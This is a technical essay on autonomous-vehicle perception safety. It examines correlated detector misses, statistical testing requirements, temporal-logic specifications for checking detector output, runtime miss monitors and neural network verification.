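The calculations that turn an encounter requirement into a per-frame miss rate assume that misses are independent. This assumption is doubtful for a learned detector, because a trained network produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, and successive frames of an object are almost the same input. Whatever caused a miss in one frame is therefore usually still there in the next.

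### The same network and nearly the same image

A plain feedforward detector has no memory, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get the same image wrong every time, as Pai points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A miss rate of 10% therefore describes how often the network receives images that it can't handle. Detectors that combine several frames do have a memory, but their successive inputs are even more alike than single frames because they share most of their frames.

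Successive images are alike because little happens between them. The car in the opening example moves only 0.56 m, so a pedestrian who is 40 m away and 60 pixels tall in one image is less than one pixel taller in the next, in the same clothes and the same light.

Even so, the detector may find the object in the next frame, because the two images are not identical. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases in which a detector loses an object for a single frame. It counts a frame as such a case if the confidence score is at least 0.5 in the frames before and after, and the score in between is below 0.6 and at least 10% lower than in the frame before. A small change in the image can therefore push a score below the threshold, and the next small change can push it back. How often misses persist depends on what causes them.

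### Causes that change and causes that stay

Salay and colleagues contrast two causes of repeated errors about an oncoming vehicle's position. If precipitation disturbs the sensor, they treat each frame's error as independent, presumably because the drops or flakes have moved by the next frame. If the vehicle's surface reflects the signal poorly, the errors are not independent, because the surface stays the same for the whole encounter. Errors from random sensor noise are also independent, while those caused by an object's shape, colour or size are not.

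Even precipitation is only partly an exception, because rain lasts longer than a frame. Suppose a detector misses an airport sign in 5% of images in dry weather and 55% in heavy rain, and it rains heavily on one approach in ten. The average miss rate is then 10%, the rate allowed in Pai's runway example. Even if misses are independent within each approach, the system fails to confirm more than half of the signs it passes in heavy rain. Across all approaches, it fails to confirm about 5% of signs, roughly 260 times the target of 2×10⁻⁴.

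Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a typical lasting cause of misses in the KITTI driving recordings. A lidar detector loses a distant car for three frames after tracking it for some time. They attribute the gap to the car's distance and its laser-absorbing black surface, neither of which changes much in a few tenths of a second.

A detector can also miss a whole category of people. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, tested YOLOv5, a widely used camera detector, in the CARLA driving simulator. With weather and clothing contrast fixed, it consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to trigger braking, while its detection of adults was more stable. It also consistently missed the children in 50% fog. The car hit the child in every scenario where the detector failed.

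After further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children, the collision rate in those scenarios fell to zero in normal weather. Retraining on only 50 examples of failures made almost no difference. Bennaceur and colleagues also left the network unchanged and had the car brake gently once confidence reached 30%, and the car then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. This suggests that the network usually responded to the children, but with a score below the normal threshold. These experiments were small and simulated, so the collision rates are weak evidence about real roads. They do show that the misses counted in a pooled recall figure can be concentrated in one group of people.

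Salay and colleagues' calculation for the stopped car assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. They write that this is appropriate for typical cars, but acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. They suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

The correction could be large. The paper's bound for ordinary scenes is about 1.2×10⁻⁵ per encounter. If one stopped car in 10,000 is so unusual that the detector never finds it, those cars add 10⁻⁴ per encounter, more than eight times the bound. They would raise the average miss rate by only about 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 1,479 frames would probably not contain such a car.

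### A miss rate of 10% with different amounts of persistence

The two-state process that Piazzoni and colleagues used to simulate gaps also shows how much persistence matters. With $a$ and $b$ again the probabilities of losing and regaining an object in each frame, a miss repeats with probability $r=1-b$. If the long-run miss rate is $p$, the probability that $k$ given frames in a row are all misses is

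$$p\,r^{\,k-1}$$

The miss rate is 10% in every row of the table, so when misses last longer, they also start less often. The stopped-car case has fourteen misses, and the failure condition for the runway sign is seven misses in twelve images.

| Chance that a miss repeats | Average run | A given 14 frames are all misses | At least 7 misses in 12 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 frames | 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.0×10⁻⁵ |
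| 0.2 | 1.3 frames | 8.2×10⁻¹¹ | 4.4×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 1.1×10⁻² |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 2.5×10⁻² | 8.1×10⁻² |

The probability of 14 consecutive misses rises by a factor of more than a trillion from the first row to the last. The runway system exceeds its target of 2×10⁻⁴ once the chance of a repeat reaches 0.2, when the average run of misses is only slightly longer than with independent misses.

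Persistence also makes improvements to the detector less effective. When a miss repeats with probability 0.9, most failures consist of one long run of misses, so halving the number of runs only about halves the failures instead of cutting them about a hundredfold. To meet the target, the detector would need a miss rate of about 0.025%, compared with 12.4% under independence.

This model can still be too optimistic, because it gives the detector another chance to recover in each new frame. In the last row, the chance of missing an object in all 55 frames of the stopped-car encounter is about 3×10⁻⁴. If the miss rate were 10% because the detector could never find one object in ten, that chance would be 10%.

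Some calculations remain valid when errors cluster. *MTBF Model for AVs* treats the number of perception errors as a Poisson variable, the standard model for independent events, and multiplies the error rate by the probability of a dangerous traffic situation to get a collision rate. Average error counts can be added whether or not errors cluster, so the result is still valid if a failure that lasts several frames counts as one error. But the calculation also assumes that errors are independent of dangerous situations, and an oddly shaped truck stopped in the lane is both hard to detect and dangerous.

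### How much real misses cluster

Published evaluations rarely report the chance that a miss repeats, but the figures in the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, allow a rough estimate of how much misses cluster. In the independent verification test, the detector alone failed 210 times to detect a pedestrian within 80 m. The reported percentages imply about 150,000 five-frame windows. If the misses had been scattered at random among that many frames, about three windows would have contained two or more, but about 200 did. Some of the excess may come from sequences that were difficult throughout, and the images were simulated, but independence does not fit these data even approximately.

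Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted the two-state process to recorded sensor data. They ran Baidu Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, and counted how often objects changed between detected and missed. They estimated separate probabilities for each zone around the car and for four levels of visibility, because a single process for all objects would ignore the effects of distance and obstruction. nuScenes is labeled only twice a second, so the fitted process describes changes over half-second steps and can't show whether a miss at 10 or 30 Hz lasts one frame or several.

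*Following the Flow* (2026) examines a different sensor, the event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete images. It measures each small target's longest run of misses as a share of the time the target was present, so the runs don't convert directly into a number of frames. The detectors used for comparison often gave "bursty and intermittent" responses, with short periods of frequent detection between periods of few detections.

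Programs that use a detector's history provide indirect evidence, because if misses persist, a tracker that models this should perform better. Motro and Ghosh gave each tracked object a hidden property, "detectable" or not, that changes according to a two-state process. For the black car, three misses in a row reduce the estimated probability that the car still exists from 0.999 to 0.11 if the tracker assumes independent misses at a rate of 5%, but only to 0.875 if it assumes persistent misses. These figures imply that the persistent model makes three misses in a row about 56 times as likely as the independent model does. Motro and Ghosh chose these parameters for illustration and did not measure them.

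On the first ten KITTI tracking scenes, the change raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 for a simple lidar detector, but only from 86.4 to 86.6 for a much stronger one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the stronger detector had few unexplained misses left, because the tracker already allowed for blocked views and accepted low-confidence detections. The small gain is therefore weak evidence for or against persistence.

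*TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts a detector's failures from its internal activity. When set to catch 80% of failures, the version that used several frames had a false alarm rate of 0.502, compared with 0.535 for a matching single-frame version. Earlier frames thus contain some information about failure in the current frame, though most of the information the monitor can use is in the current frame itself.

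### Independence for setting requirements

Pai describes successive images as a correlated series, which violates the binomial formula's assumption of independence. The defence for using the formula anyway is that it serves only to set the requirements. Testers must verify the network on realistic, correlated image sequences.

Pai adds that random misses lie between a network that is always right (the best case) and one that is always wrong (the worst), and concludes that requirements based on random misses are the minimum needed. But networks should be compared at the same miss rate, and at a given rate, a network that misses at random is much safer than one that concentrates its misses on a few signs.

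We can test the defence on the network that misses the same one sign in ten in all twelve images. This network meets the per-image limit exactly, but it fails 500 times as often as the encounter target allows.

An even worse arrangement is possible. A failure takes only seven misses, so a network that never wasted a miss could fail on 17% of signs at the same miss rate. Without any assumption about how misses are arranged, the most that a miss rate can guarantee is

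$$P(\text{at least 7 misses in 12})\le\frac{12\,p}{7}$$

To keep this below 2×10⁻⁴, the miss rate would have to be at most 1.2×10⁻⁴, or about one image in 8,600. The independence assumption accounts for the difference between 1.2×10⁻⁴ and 0.124.

Pai can answer this objection, because the first requirement that testers must verify on correlated data is the encounter target itself. They would therefore have to count the signs that the system fails to confirm, and the network in the example would fail that test almost at once. The defence is sound in this form, but it reduces the per-image limit to a number for developers to aim for during training. Meeting the limit is not evidence that the system is safe. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a network that missed exactly every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5 and still confirm every sign.

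### Counting encounters

If one sign can account for all twelve misses, its twelve images are not independent evidence. The natural unit for a test is then the encounter, which the system either passes or fails, as in Patel and Jung's approach.

Their formula for tests without failures has a convenient approximation, the rule of three. If $n$ independent encounters produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the probability of failure is below

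$$\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is used because a system with a failure probability of $3/n$ would complete $n$ encounters without a failure only about 5% of the time. For a target of 2×10⁻⁴, testers need about 15,000 signs, all confirmed, which is less than half the number needed at 99.9% confidence.

A single failure raises the number of signs needed for 95% confidence to about 23,700. A system that only just meets the target would fail three times in 15,000 encounters on average, so it would almost certainly not pass. Even a system ten times better than the target has about a one in four chance of at least one failure. Developers who want to pass on the first attempt therefore need a large margin.

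The encounters also have to differ. Taxiing past the same sign 15,000 times in similar light mostly repeats one test. For the same reason, a large fleet doesn't average out a persistent weakness. If every aircraft runs the same network and one misses a sign because the sign's paint is faded, the others will probably miss it too.

Frames still carry some information beyond the first one in each encounter. For a long recording described by the two-state process, $n$ frames give about as precise an estimate of the miss rate as

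$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=1-a-b$$

independent frames. With a miss rate of 10% and a repeat probability of 0.5, 1,000 frames are worth about 385 independent ones. At a repeat probability of 0.9 they are worth 59. A confidence interval calculated from the full 1,000 would then be about four times too narrow. More frames from the same drives improve the estimate of the average, but they add little evidence about rare objects that the drives never encountered.

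### A bound that allows for persistent failures

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, account for correlated failures in a safety guarantee. Their system, CORE, guides a mobile robot around places that are dangerous because of their context, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign or the area behind a line of traffic cones. A vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, identifies these places as the robot moves. Ravichandran et al. note that a region hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next.

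They deal with this in two steps. They set aside a share γ of the total permitted risk δ for situations in which the model may fail however often it looks. For all other situations they use a detection probability $m(r)$, which depends on the distance $r$ to the unsafe region and is deliberately set low to allow for the remaining correlation. The robot must then collect enough observations, $k$, to satisfy

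$$\int_0^\infty \frac{c\,(1-m(r))^k}{(r+\ell)\,Z}\,dr\;\le\;\frac{c\,(\delta-\gamma)}{\ell}$$

where $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The left side is an upper limit on the average of $c/(r+\ell)$, a quantity that grows as the nearest undetected region gets closer and reaches $c/\ell$ on contact. If its average stays below a fraction δ − γ of that value, Ville's inequality, a result about random processes that don't grow on average, limits the chance of ever reaching contact to δ − γ. Adding the share set aside brings the total risk to at most δ.

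The factor $(1-m(r))^k$ multiplies repeated misses together, the same step that causes trouble in the binomial formula. The guarantee depends on $m(r)$ being low enough and on the situations it doesn't cover fitting within γ. In a separate test on 100 images, the model identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. A second look would reduce the chance of a miss from 15% to about 2% if the errors were independent, but would not reduce it at all if every error persisted.

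Ravichandran and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and γ to a third of that, to guarantee that the robot completes at least 90% of its trajectories safely. In simulation, CORE succeeded in 28 of 30 tasks designed to lead the robot into danger (93%). On a real robot, it succeeded in 13 of 15 (87%). Most of the extra failures on the real robot came from placing hazards wrongly on the map or misidentifying objects. Both samples are too small to confirm or refute a 90% guarantee.

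The same approach would require many more examples for the runway sign. With a permitted risk of 0.1, the rule of three requires about 90 varied situations to show that undetectable ones account for at most a third of the risk. With a permitted risk of 2×10⁻⁴, at most one sign in 15,000 could be undetectable, and showing this would take about 45,000 different signs without a persistent failure.

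## Writing sequence requirements in temporal logic

The 1-in-5 rule for misses can be read in several ways. Writing such a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, requires choosing one reading. A program can then check whether a trace satisfies the requirement.

### Always, eventually and next

For a single object, three facts about each frame are enough: *present*, *detected* and *miss* (present but not detected). Temporal operators connect these facts across frames:

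- □φ ("always") means that φ is true in this frame and every later one.
- ◇φ ("eventually") means that φ is true in this frame or some later one.
- ○φ ("next") means that φ is true in the next frame.

A subscript limits how far ahead an operator looks, so ◇ with the subscript ≤ *k* covers this frame and the next *k*. A run limit of *k* then becomes

$$\Box\,(\text{present}\rightarrow\Diamond_{\le k}\,\text{detected})$$

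The formula means that whenever the object is present, a detection follows within *k* frames. In strip B of the ten-frame example, the detector misses the object in frames 4 to 7 and detects it again in frame 8, so the formula is true of that strip for *k* = 4 and false for *k* = 3.

The sliding-window reading of the 1-in-5 rule requires four frames without a miss after each miss:

$$\Box\,\big(\text{miss}\rightarrow\bigcirc\neg\text{miss}\wedge\bigcirc^2\neg\text{miss}\wedge\bigcirc^3\neg\text{miss}\wedge\bigcirc^4\neg\text{miss}\big)$$

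Here ○² means "two frames from now", and so on.

The same method becomes unwieldy when a rule allows more misses. To say "at most *m* misses in any *n* frames" with these operators, the formula has to rule out every way of placing *m* further misses in the *n* − 1 frames after a first one. There are $\binom{n-1}{m}$ ways, which is 4 for the 1-in-5 rule, 36 for 2 in 10, and about 4×10²⁰ for 20 in 100. Reusing repeated parts of the formula cuts the last figure to around 2,000 parts, but the result is still too long to read comfortably. A program can instead keep a counter, adding one when a miss enters the window and subtracting one when it leaves. Rules of this kind are therefore better handled by a logic with a counting operator, or by a few lines of ordinary code beside the formula.

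### When the recording ends or the object leaves

The 1-in-5 formula gives wrong results near the end of a trace. In the last frame, ○φ is false because there is no next frame, so a single miss in any of the last four frames would break the rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a weak "next" that is true when no next frame exists, and a weak "previous" that is true in the first frame.

An object that leaves causes a similar problem for the run limit. Suppose *k* is 5 and the detector misses a pedestrian in the last two frames before the pedestrian walks out of view. No detection follows, so the formula is false, although the run lasted only two frames. It is safer to forbid the run itself:

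$$\Box\,\neg\big(\text{miss}\wedge\bigcirc\text{miss}\wedge\dots\wedge\bigcirc^{k}\text{miss}\big)$$

With the ordinary "next", only *k* + 1 consecutive misses can break this formula. But an object that is visible for *k* frames or fewer can now pass entirely undetected, so a first-detection deadline of *n* frames needs its own formula:

$$\Box\,\big((\text{present}\wedge\ominus_w\neg\text{present})\rightarrow\Diamond_{\le n-1}\,\text{detected}\big)$$

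The symbol ⊖ with subscript *w* is the weak "previous", so the condition on the left picks out the object's first frame. The formula is false if the object leaves undetected before the deadline. It is also false if the recording stops too early, so testers should discard encounters cut short by the end of the file.

### Objects instead of signals

Engineers commonly use metric temporal logic (MTL) and signal temporal logic (STL) to test control systems. Formulas in these logics refer to a fixed set of signals, such as speed and brake pressure, each of which has a value at every moment, but a detector produces a list that may hold two objects in one frame and nine in the next. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues point out in *PerceMon* (2021) that engineers can create separate signals for a fixed number of objects, but cannot build a monitor this way for an arbitrary number. These logics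 also cannot compare an object in one frame with an object in another.

Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues (2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic*. Its quantifiers, "for every object" (∀) and "there is an object" (∃), range over the objects in a frame's list. Its frozen time variables store a frame's number so that a later part of the formula can refer back to it. Functions look up an object's class *C* and confidence *P* in a given frame.

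Fainekos, Amor and colleagues (2020), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application, give an example for a car following a cyclist. If the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must still report the same object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in the next five frames:

$$\Box\Big(x.\,\forall id@x,\ \big(C(x,id)=\text{Cyclist}\wedge P(x,id)>0.7\big)\rightarrow\Box\big(y.\,(x\le y\wedge y\le x+5)\rightarrow C(y,id)=\text{Cyclist}\wedge P(y,id)>0.6\big)\Big)$$

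| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | In every frame of the trace, |
| *x*. | store this frame's number as *x*. |
| ∀*id*@*x* | For every object *id* listed in frame *x*, |
| *C*(*x*, *id*) = Cyclist ∧ *P*(*x*, *id*) > 0.7 | if its class is "cyclist" and its confidence is above 0.7, |
| → □ | then in this frame and every later one, |
| *y*. | store the frame's number as *y*, and |
| (*x* ≤ *y* ∧ *y* ≤ *x* + 5) → | if *y* is at most five frames after *x*, |
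| *C*(*y*, *id*) = Cyclist ∧ *P*(*y*, *id*) > 0.6 | the same object must be a cyclist with confidence above 0.6. |

If frame *y* does not list the object, the last part is false. So the formula catches misses as well as low scores, as long as the detector was confident about the cyclist in at least one of the previous five frames.

The gap between 0.7 and 0.6 keeps small fluctuations from counting as violations, but it also allows an object's score to decline gradually until the detector loses the object. If a cyclist scores 0.75 once and then 0.65 for five frames, the detector can lose the cyclist in the next frame without violating the formula, because no recent score was above 0.7.

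Fainekos and colleagues ran a detector called SqueezeDet on a KITTI recording and checked its output against a temporal logic formula. The output violated the formula because the detector reported a pedestrian in place of a cyclist in frames 84 and 85. They then relaxed the formula to accept a pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position, and the output satisfied it. They justify the relaxation only for a vehicle whose motion prediction can tolerate this change of class. Uber's software in Tempe could not, because it discarded an object's history whenever the label changed.

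### Who is object 2?

All of this depends on identity numbers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues list SqueezeDet's output for six KITTI frames, covering 0.2 s. The table shows the entries for object 2.

| Frame | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
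| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

Frame 0 triggers the cyclist formula, and of the next five frames, only frame 5 meets its condition. Frames 2 and 4 probably contain different errors, though they look alike. In frame 2, the box is as wide as before and only the label has changed. In frame 4, the box is half as wide and almost matches the box of a separate pedestrian, listed as object 3 in frames 3 and 5. The detector seems to have missed the cyclist in frame 4 and given the number 2 to the pedestrian. The formula is violated either way, but an engineer who trusted the object numbers would look for a classification error instead of a missed detection.

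TQTL can also return a number instead of true or false. A score of 0.62 against a limit of 0.6 has a quality of 0.02. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "always" takes the lowest over all frames. A comparison of classes gives plus or minus infinity. The sign of the result shows whether the trace satisfies the formula, but the size can be misleading. An implication is true if its condition is false, so its value cannot fall below the negative of the condition's value. If a cyclist scores 0.75 and then vanishes from the detections, the cyclist formula returns −0.05. If the cyclist scores 0.95 first, it returns −0.25. The detector misses the cyclist completely in both cases, and the results differ only because of its earlier confidence.

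### Adding boxes and areas

TQTL can't express the requirement that an object's box in one frame overlap its box in the next, which is a basic test for objects that jump across the image. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed, adds operators that treat boxes as sets of points. In STPL, σ(*a*) is the region object *a* occupies, ⊓ is the intersection of two regions, and another operator tests whether a region is empty. Formulas can compare areas and distances in two or three dimensions. They can also measure the time (τ − *x*) or the number of frames (𝓕 − *x*) since a stored frame *x*.

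STPL has no operator for counting the frames in which something was true. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention a rule that an object must have the right class in at least 4 of 5 frames, but an STPL formula for that rule would have to list the combinations of frames.

With overlap available, a run limit no longer needs someone to supply "detected" for each object. Suppose the trace holds both hand-labelled objects and the detector's output, marked *Label* and *Det*. Two added functions are enough for this, since STPL allows new ones. The run limit is then

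$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\Big(\textit{Label}(a)\rightarrow\Diamond\big(\mathcal F-x\le k\wedge\exists c.\exists b.\,(c=a\wedge\textit{Det}(b)\wedge \textit{Area}(\sigma(c)\sqcap\sigma(b))\ge 0.5\,\textit{Area}(\sigma(c)))\big)\Big)$$

For every labelled object *a*, some frame at most *k* frames later must contain a detection *b* that covers at least half of the same object, called *c* in that frame. This makes the matching rule part of the requirement. Like the first run-limit formula, this version counts an object that leaves soon after a miss as a violation.

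### Checks that need no ground truth

That formula needs labels, which are available for test recordings but not while a car is driving on the road. Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, note that the cyclist requirement needs no labels. It only checks whether the detector's outputs are consistent with each other. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, propose TQTL formulas as a measure of quality where no labels exist, and use them to compare SqueezeDet with another detector, YOLO.

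| Requirement | Needs to know what was really there? |
|---|---|
| No run of more than *k* misses | Yes |
| At most 1 miss in any 5 frames | Yes |
| First detection within *n* frames | Yes |
| A confident cyclist stays a cyclist for five frames | No |
| An object's boxes overlap from frame to frame | No |
| A car close ahead was already listed in the previous frame | No |
| An object that vanishes in mid-image was hidden by another | No |

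The last two checks come closest to testing for misses. A car that suddenly appears close ahead was probably there before, so the detector probably found it late. Daniel Kang and colleagues use similar reasoning in their "flickering" assertion about objects that disappear from the output and soon return.

A detector that misses an object in every frame passes all of these checks. Suppose it never lists a certain pedestrian. Its output is then identical to that of a perfect detector on the same road without the pedestrian. A consistency check uses only the output, so it must give the same result in both cases, and rejecting that output would raise false alarms on empty roads. The definitions of the logic lead to the same result, because "for every object" ranges over the objects listed in a frame and is true if the list is empty.

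A worse detector can do better on consistency checks. A detector that finds a pedestrian in every other frame may fail several checks, while one that never finds the pedestrian fails none. A team that tuned the confidence threshold to reduce violations could therefore raise it so far that the detector stopped reporting hard objects at all.

Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues use a TQTL formula to find image sequences in which a standard detector fails to detect pedestrians accurately, then apply a second model specialised for bad weather. Comparing two detectors can reveal an object that one of them never detects, but not an object that both miss.

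Labels can be inconsistent too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the check for vanishing objects to KITTI's hand-made labels instead of a detector's output. In 17 of the 21 recordings, they found cars whose "largely occluded" label did not fit the other labels. One recording of 390 images had three such frames, which the program found in less than two seconds. Testers use these labels as ground truth, so label errors carry over into any miss rate they calculate. But by the argument above, the check could not have found a car that the labellers left out of every frame.

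### What the checking costs

Nesting time variables freely makes checking hard. According to *An Efficient Algorithm for Monitoring Practical TPTL Specifications* (2016), checking one finite trace against a formula in TPTL, the logic on which TQTL and STPL build, is PSPACE-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, with no limit on time, and nobody knows a fast general method.

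Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid this by restricting the formulas. In the restricted form, a formula may not use a stored variable inside the scope of another freeze. The cyclist formula breaks this restriction as written, because it refers to *x* after freezing *y*. In STPL it needs only one freeze:

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\Big(C(a)=\text{Cyclist}\wedge P(a)>0.7\rightarrow\Box\big(\mathcal F-x\le5\rightarrow\exists b.\,(a=b\wedge C(b)=\text{Cyclist}\wedge P(b)>0.6)\big)\Big)$$

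For restricted formulas without spatial operators, the checking time grows no faster than

$$S^{\,q}\times|V|\times|\varphi|\times L^2$$

where *L* is the number of frames, *S* is the largest number of objects in a frame, *q* is the number of nested object variables, |*V*| is the number of time variables and |φ| is the length of the formula. For a fixed formula this is polynomial, but each additional object variable multiplies the time by up to *S*. Spatial operators add a further cost that depends on how the software stores regions. Simple lists of boxes can lead to exponential growth, which tree structures that divide up the image avoid.

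The next table gives measured times on a laptop, for road recordings with up to 24 objects per frame.

| Requirement | Nested object variables | 100 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object stays within a fixed area | 1 | 0.005 s | 0.008 s |
| Some object moves right in the next frame | 2 | 2.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Every object keeps exactly the same box | 2 | 16.3 s | 63.5 s |
| An object that vanishes in mid-image was hidden | 3 | 16.1 s | 46.9 s |

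At 10 Hz, 200 frames are 20 s of driving, so the last two checks took longer than the drive. Doubling the length of the recording quadrupled the time for the third requirement. If that continued, an hour of driving would take more than three weeks to check. The number of objects affects the time even more. On 25 frames, the check for vanishing objects took 0.06 s with 5 objects per frame and 20 s with 40. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider the method practical for recordings of a few hundred frames, and suggest using a faster search program to pick out the relevant parts of longer ones.

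### Checking while the vehicle moves

PerceMon checks a live stream against formulas written in a close relative of STPL. It buffers only as many recent frames as the formula needs. If a formula refers to later frames, PerceMon cannot give a verdict until they arrive. The cyclist formula needs five further frames, so at 10 Hz the verdict on a frame comes 0.5 s after that frame.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon in the CARLA driving simulator with two formulas that compare each frame only with the one before it. One requires that any object detected away from the image edges with confidence above 0.8 was also detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Excluding the edges prevents alarms about objects that enter or leave the camera's view. With ten objects, each formula took at most about 0.6 ms per frame, which is fast enough for a typical camera. The test measured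 only speed, so it does not show how many real failures the formulas caught.

A formula that looks back at earlier frames avoids the wait, but it raises the alarm about a run of misses only when the run is over. If the detector loses a cyclist for eight frames, there is no alarm until it finds the cyclist again, when the formula is violated because the previous frame had no such object. If the detector never finds the cyclist again, the alarm never comes.

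The second formula requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%. As printed, it contains a mistake that is easy to make:

$$\exists\, id_2.\,\big(id_1=id_2\Rightarrow\text{overlap}\big)$$

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so any other object in the previous frame, having a different identity number, makes the formula true regardless of the bounding boxes. The check can therefore never fail when two or more objects are in view. Replacing the arrow with "and" would fix this. Hekmatnejad and colleagues admit that STPL formulas are complex even for experts, and several of them have built PyFoReL, a simpler language for writing such formulas. Running each new formula on a trace that ought to fail would also help.

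### Looking inside the network

Some monitors use information other than the detector's output list, because the list cannot reveal an object that never appears on it. The detector's confidence scores aren't much help, because an object missing from the list has no score. Networks can also be wrong with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

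*TRIM*, the monitor whose false alarm rates gave weak evidence that misses persist, instead uses the detector's internal activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The detector is CenterPoint, a lidar network that TRIM leaves unchanged. For each channel in the chosen layers, TRIM calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses two layers and reduces each frame to 1,920 numbers. A small second network takes these numbers for the last four frames, covering 1.5 s, and estimates the probability that CenterPoint has just missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car.

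The second network learned this from 22,507 labelled frames of nuScenes, of which 3,040 contained a miss. On 6,019 test frames, it scored a random frame with a miss higher than a random frame without one with probability 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that received only the current frame. A monitor based on CenterPoint's highest confidence score reached 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score.

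TRIM's error rates are still high. When set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, it also raised an alarm in 76% of the frames without one. Misses occurred in only 15% of the test frames, so fewer than one alarm in five was right. At a setting that caught half of the misses, the false alarm rate fell to 24%, but only about a quarter of the alarms were right. TRIM's developers describe it as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. The second network takes 0.16 ms per frame on an ordinary processor.

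They also trained versions to predict misses in later frames. A version that used three layers scored 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for 0.5 s ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 s ahead. The tests do not show whether these versions give early warning of misses or only detect present misses that persist. If misses persist, a monitor that detects the present miss will often be right about the next frame too.

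TRIM can in principle detect an object that never reaches the output list, because the object may still affect the activations. But it was trained on labelled misses, so it may not detect kinds of misses absent from its training data. It also doesn't indicate which object is missing, so its alarms can't directly replace *miss* in a run limit for one object. Even if they could, a formula built on them would inherit their errors. At the setting that catches half of the misses, five misses in a row would produce five alarms in a row only 3% of the time if the alarms were independent. Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors*, showed how to estimate such error rates for a whole temporal formula from a probability model of each detector in it.

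## Why verifying one input at a time is not enough

Checking a recorded trace against a formula shows only whether that trace meets the requirement. Neural network verification also covers unrecorded inputs, because it proves a statement about every input in a set. But the statement normally concerns each input separately. It doesn't specify which frames can follow one another, and whether the detector stays within a limit on consecutive misses depends on that.

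### What a verifier proves

A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

This is a single-input property, which must hold for each input in the set on its own. For a detector, *X* might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. *Y* would contain every output that includes the pedestrian.

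Standard tools search for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. They return "satisfiable" if they find one and "unsatisfiable" if none exists, which proves the property. They can also run out of time or return "unknown".

No tool can try every image, so verifiers calculate with ranges. They start with the range of each input value and work out the ranges for each layer in turn until they reach the output. These ranges always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose a score is 0.1 + *a* − *b*, and the neurons *a* and *b* both copy the same pixel, whose value lies between 0 and 1. The score is always 0.1, but separate ranges for *a* and *b* allow anything from −0.9 to 1.1. A verifier can narrow the range by recording how each neuron depends on the input, or by splitting the input set into pieces and proving the property on each. The most successful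 tools do both on graphics processors, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

One of the competition's benchmarks tests a property close to the definition of a miss. Its detector, a reduced version of the YOLOv2 network, takes a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, and returns 845 candidate boxes. The property holds if, under every permitted change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a threshold. A counterexample is therefore a single permitted change that makes every box fail. A proof rules out a miss in the neighbourhood of one image, so it covers the next frame of a video only if that frame lies in the same neighbourhood.

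The tools solve most of the problems they are given. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled, by proof or counterexample, 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

### Queries about several networks

Competitors receive each problem as a network file and a query in the VNN-LIB language. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list VNN-LIB as the standard format for that year's 25 benchmarks.

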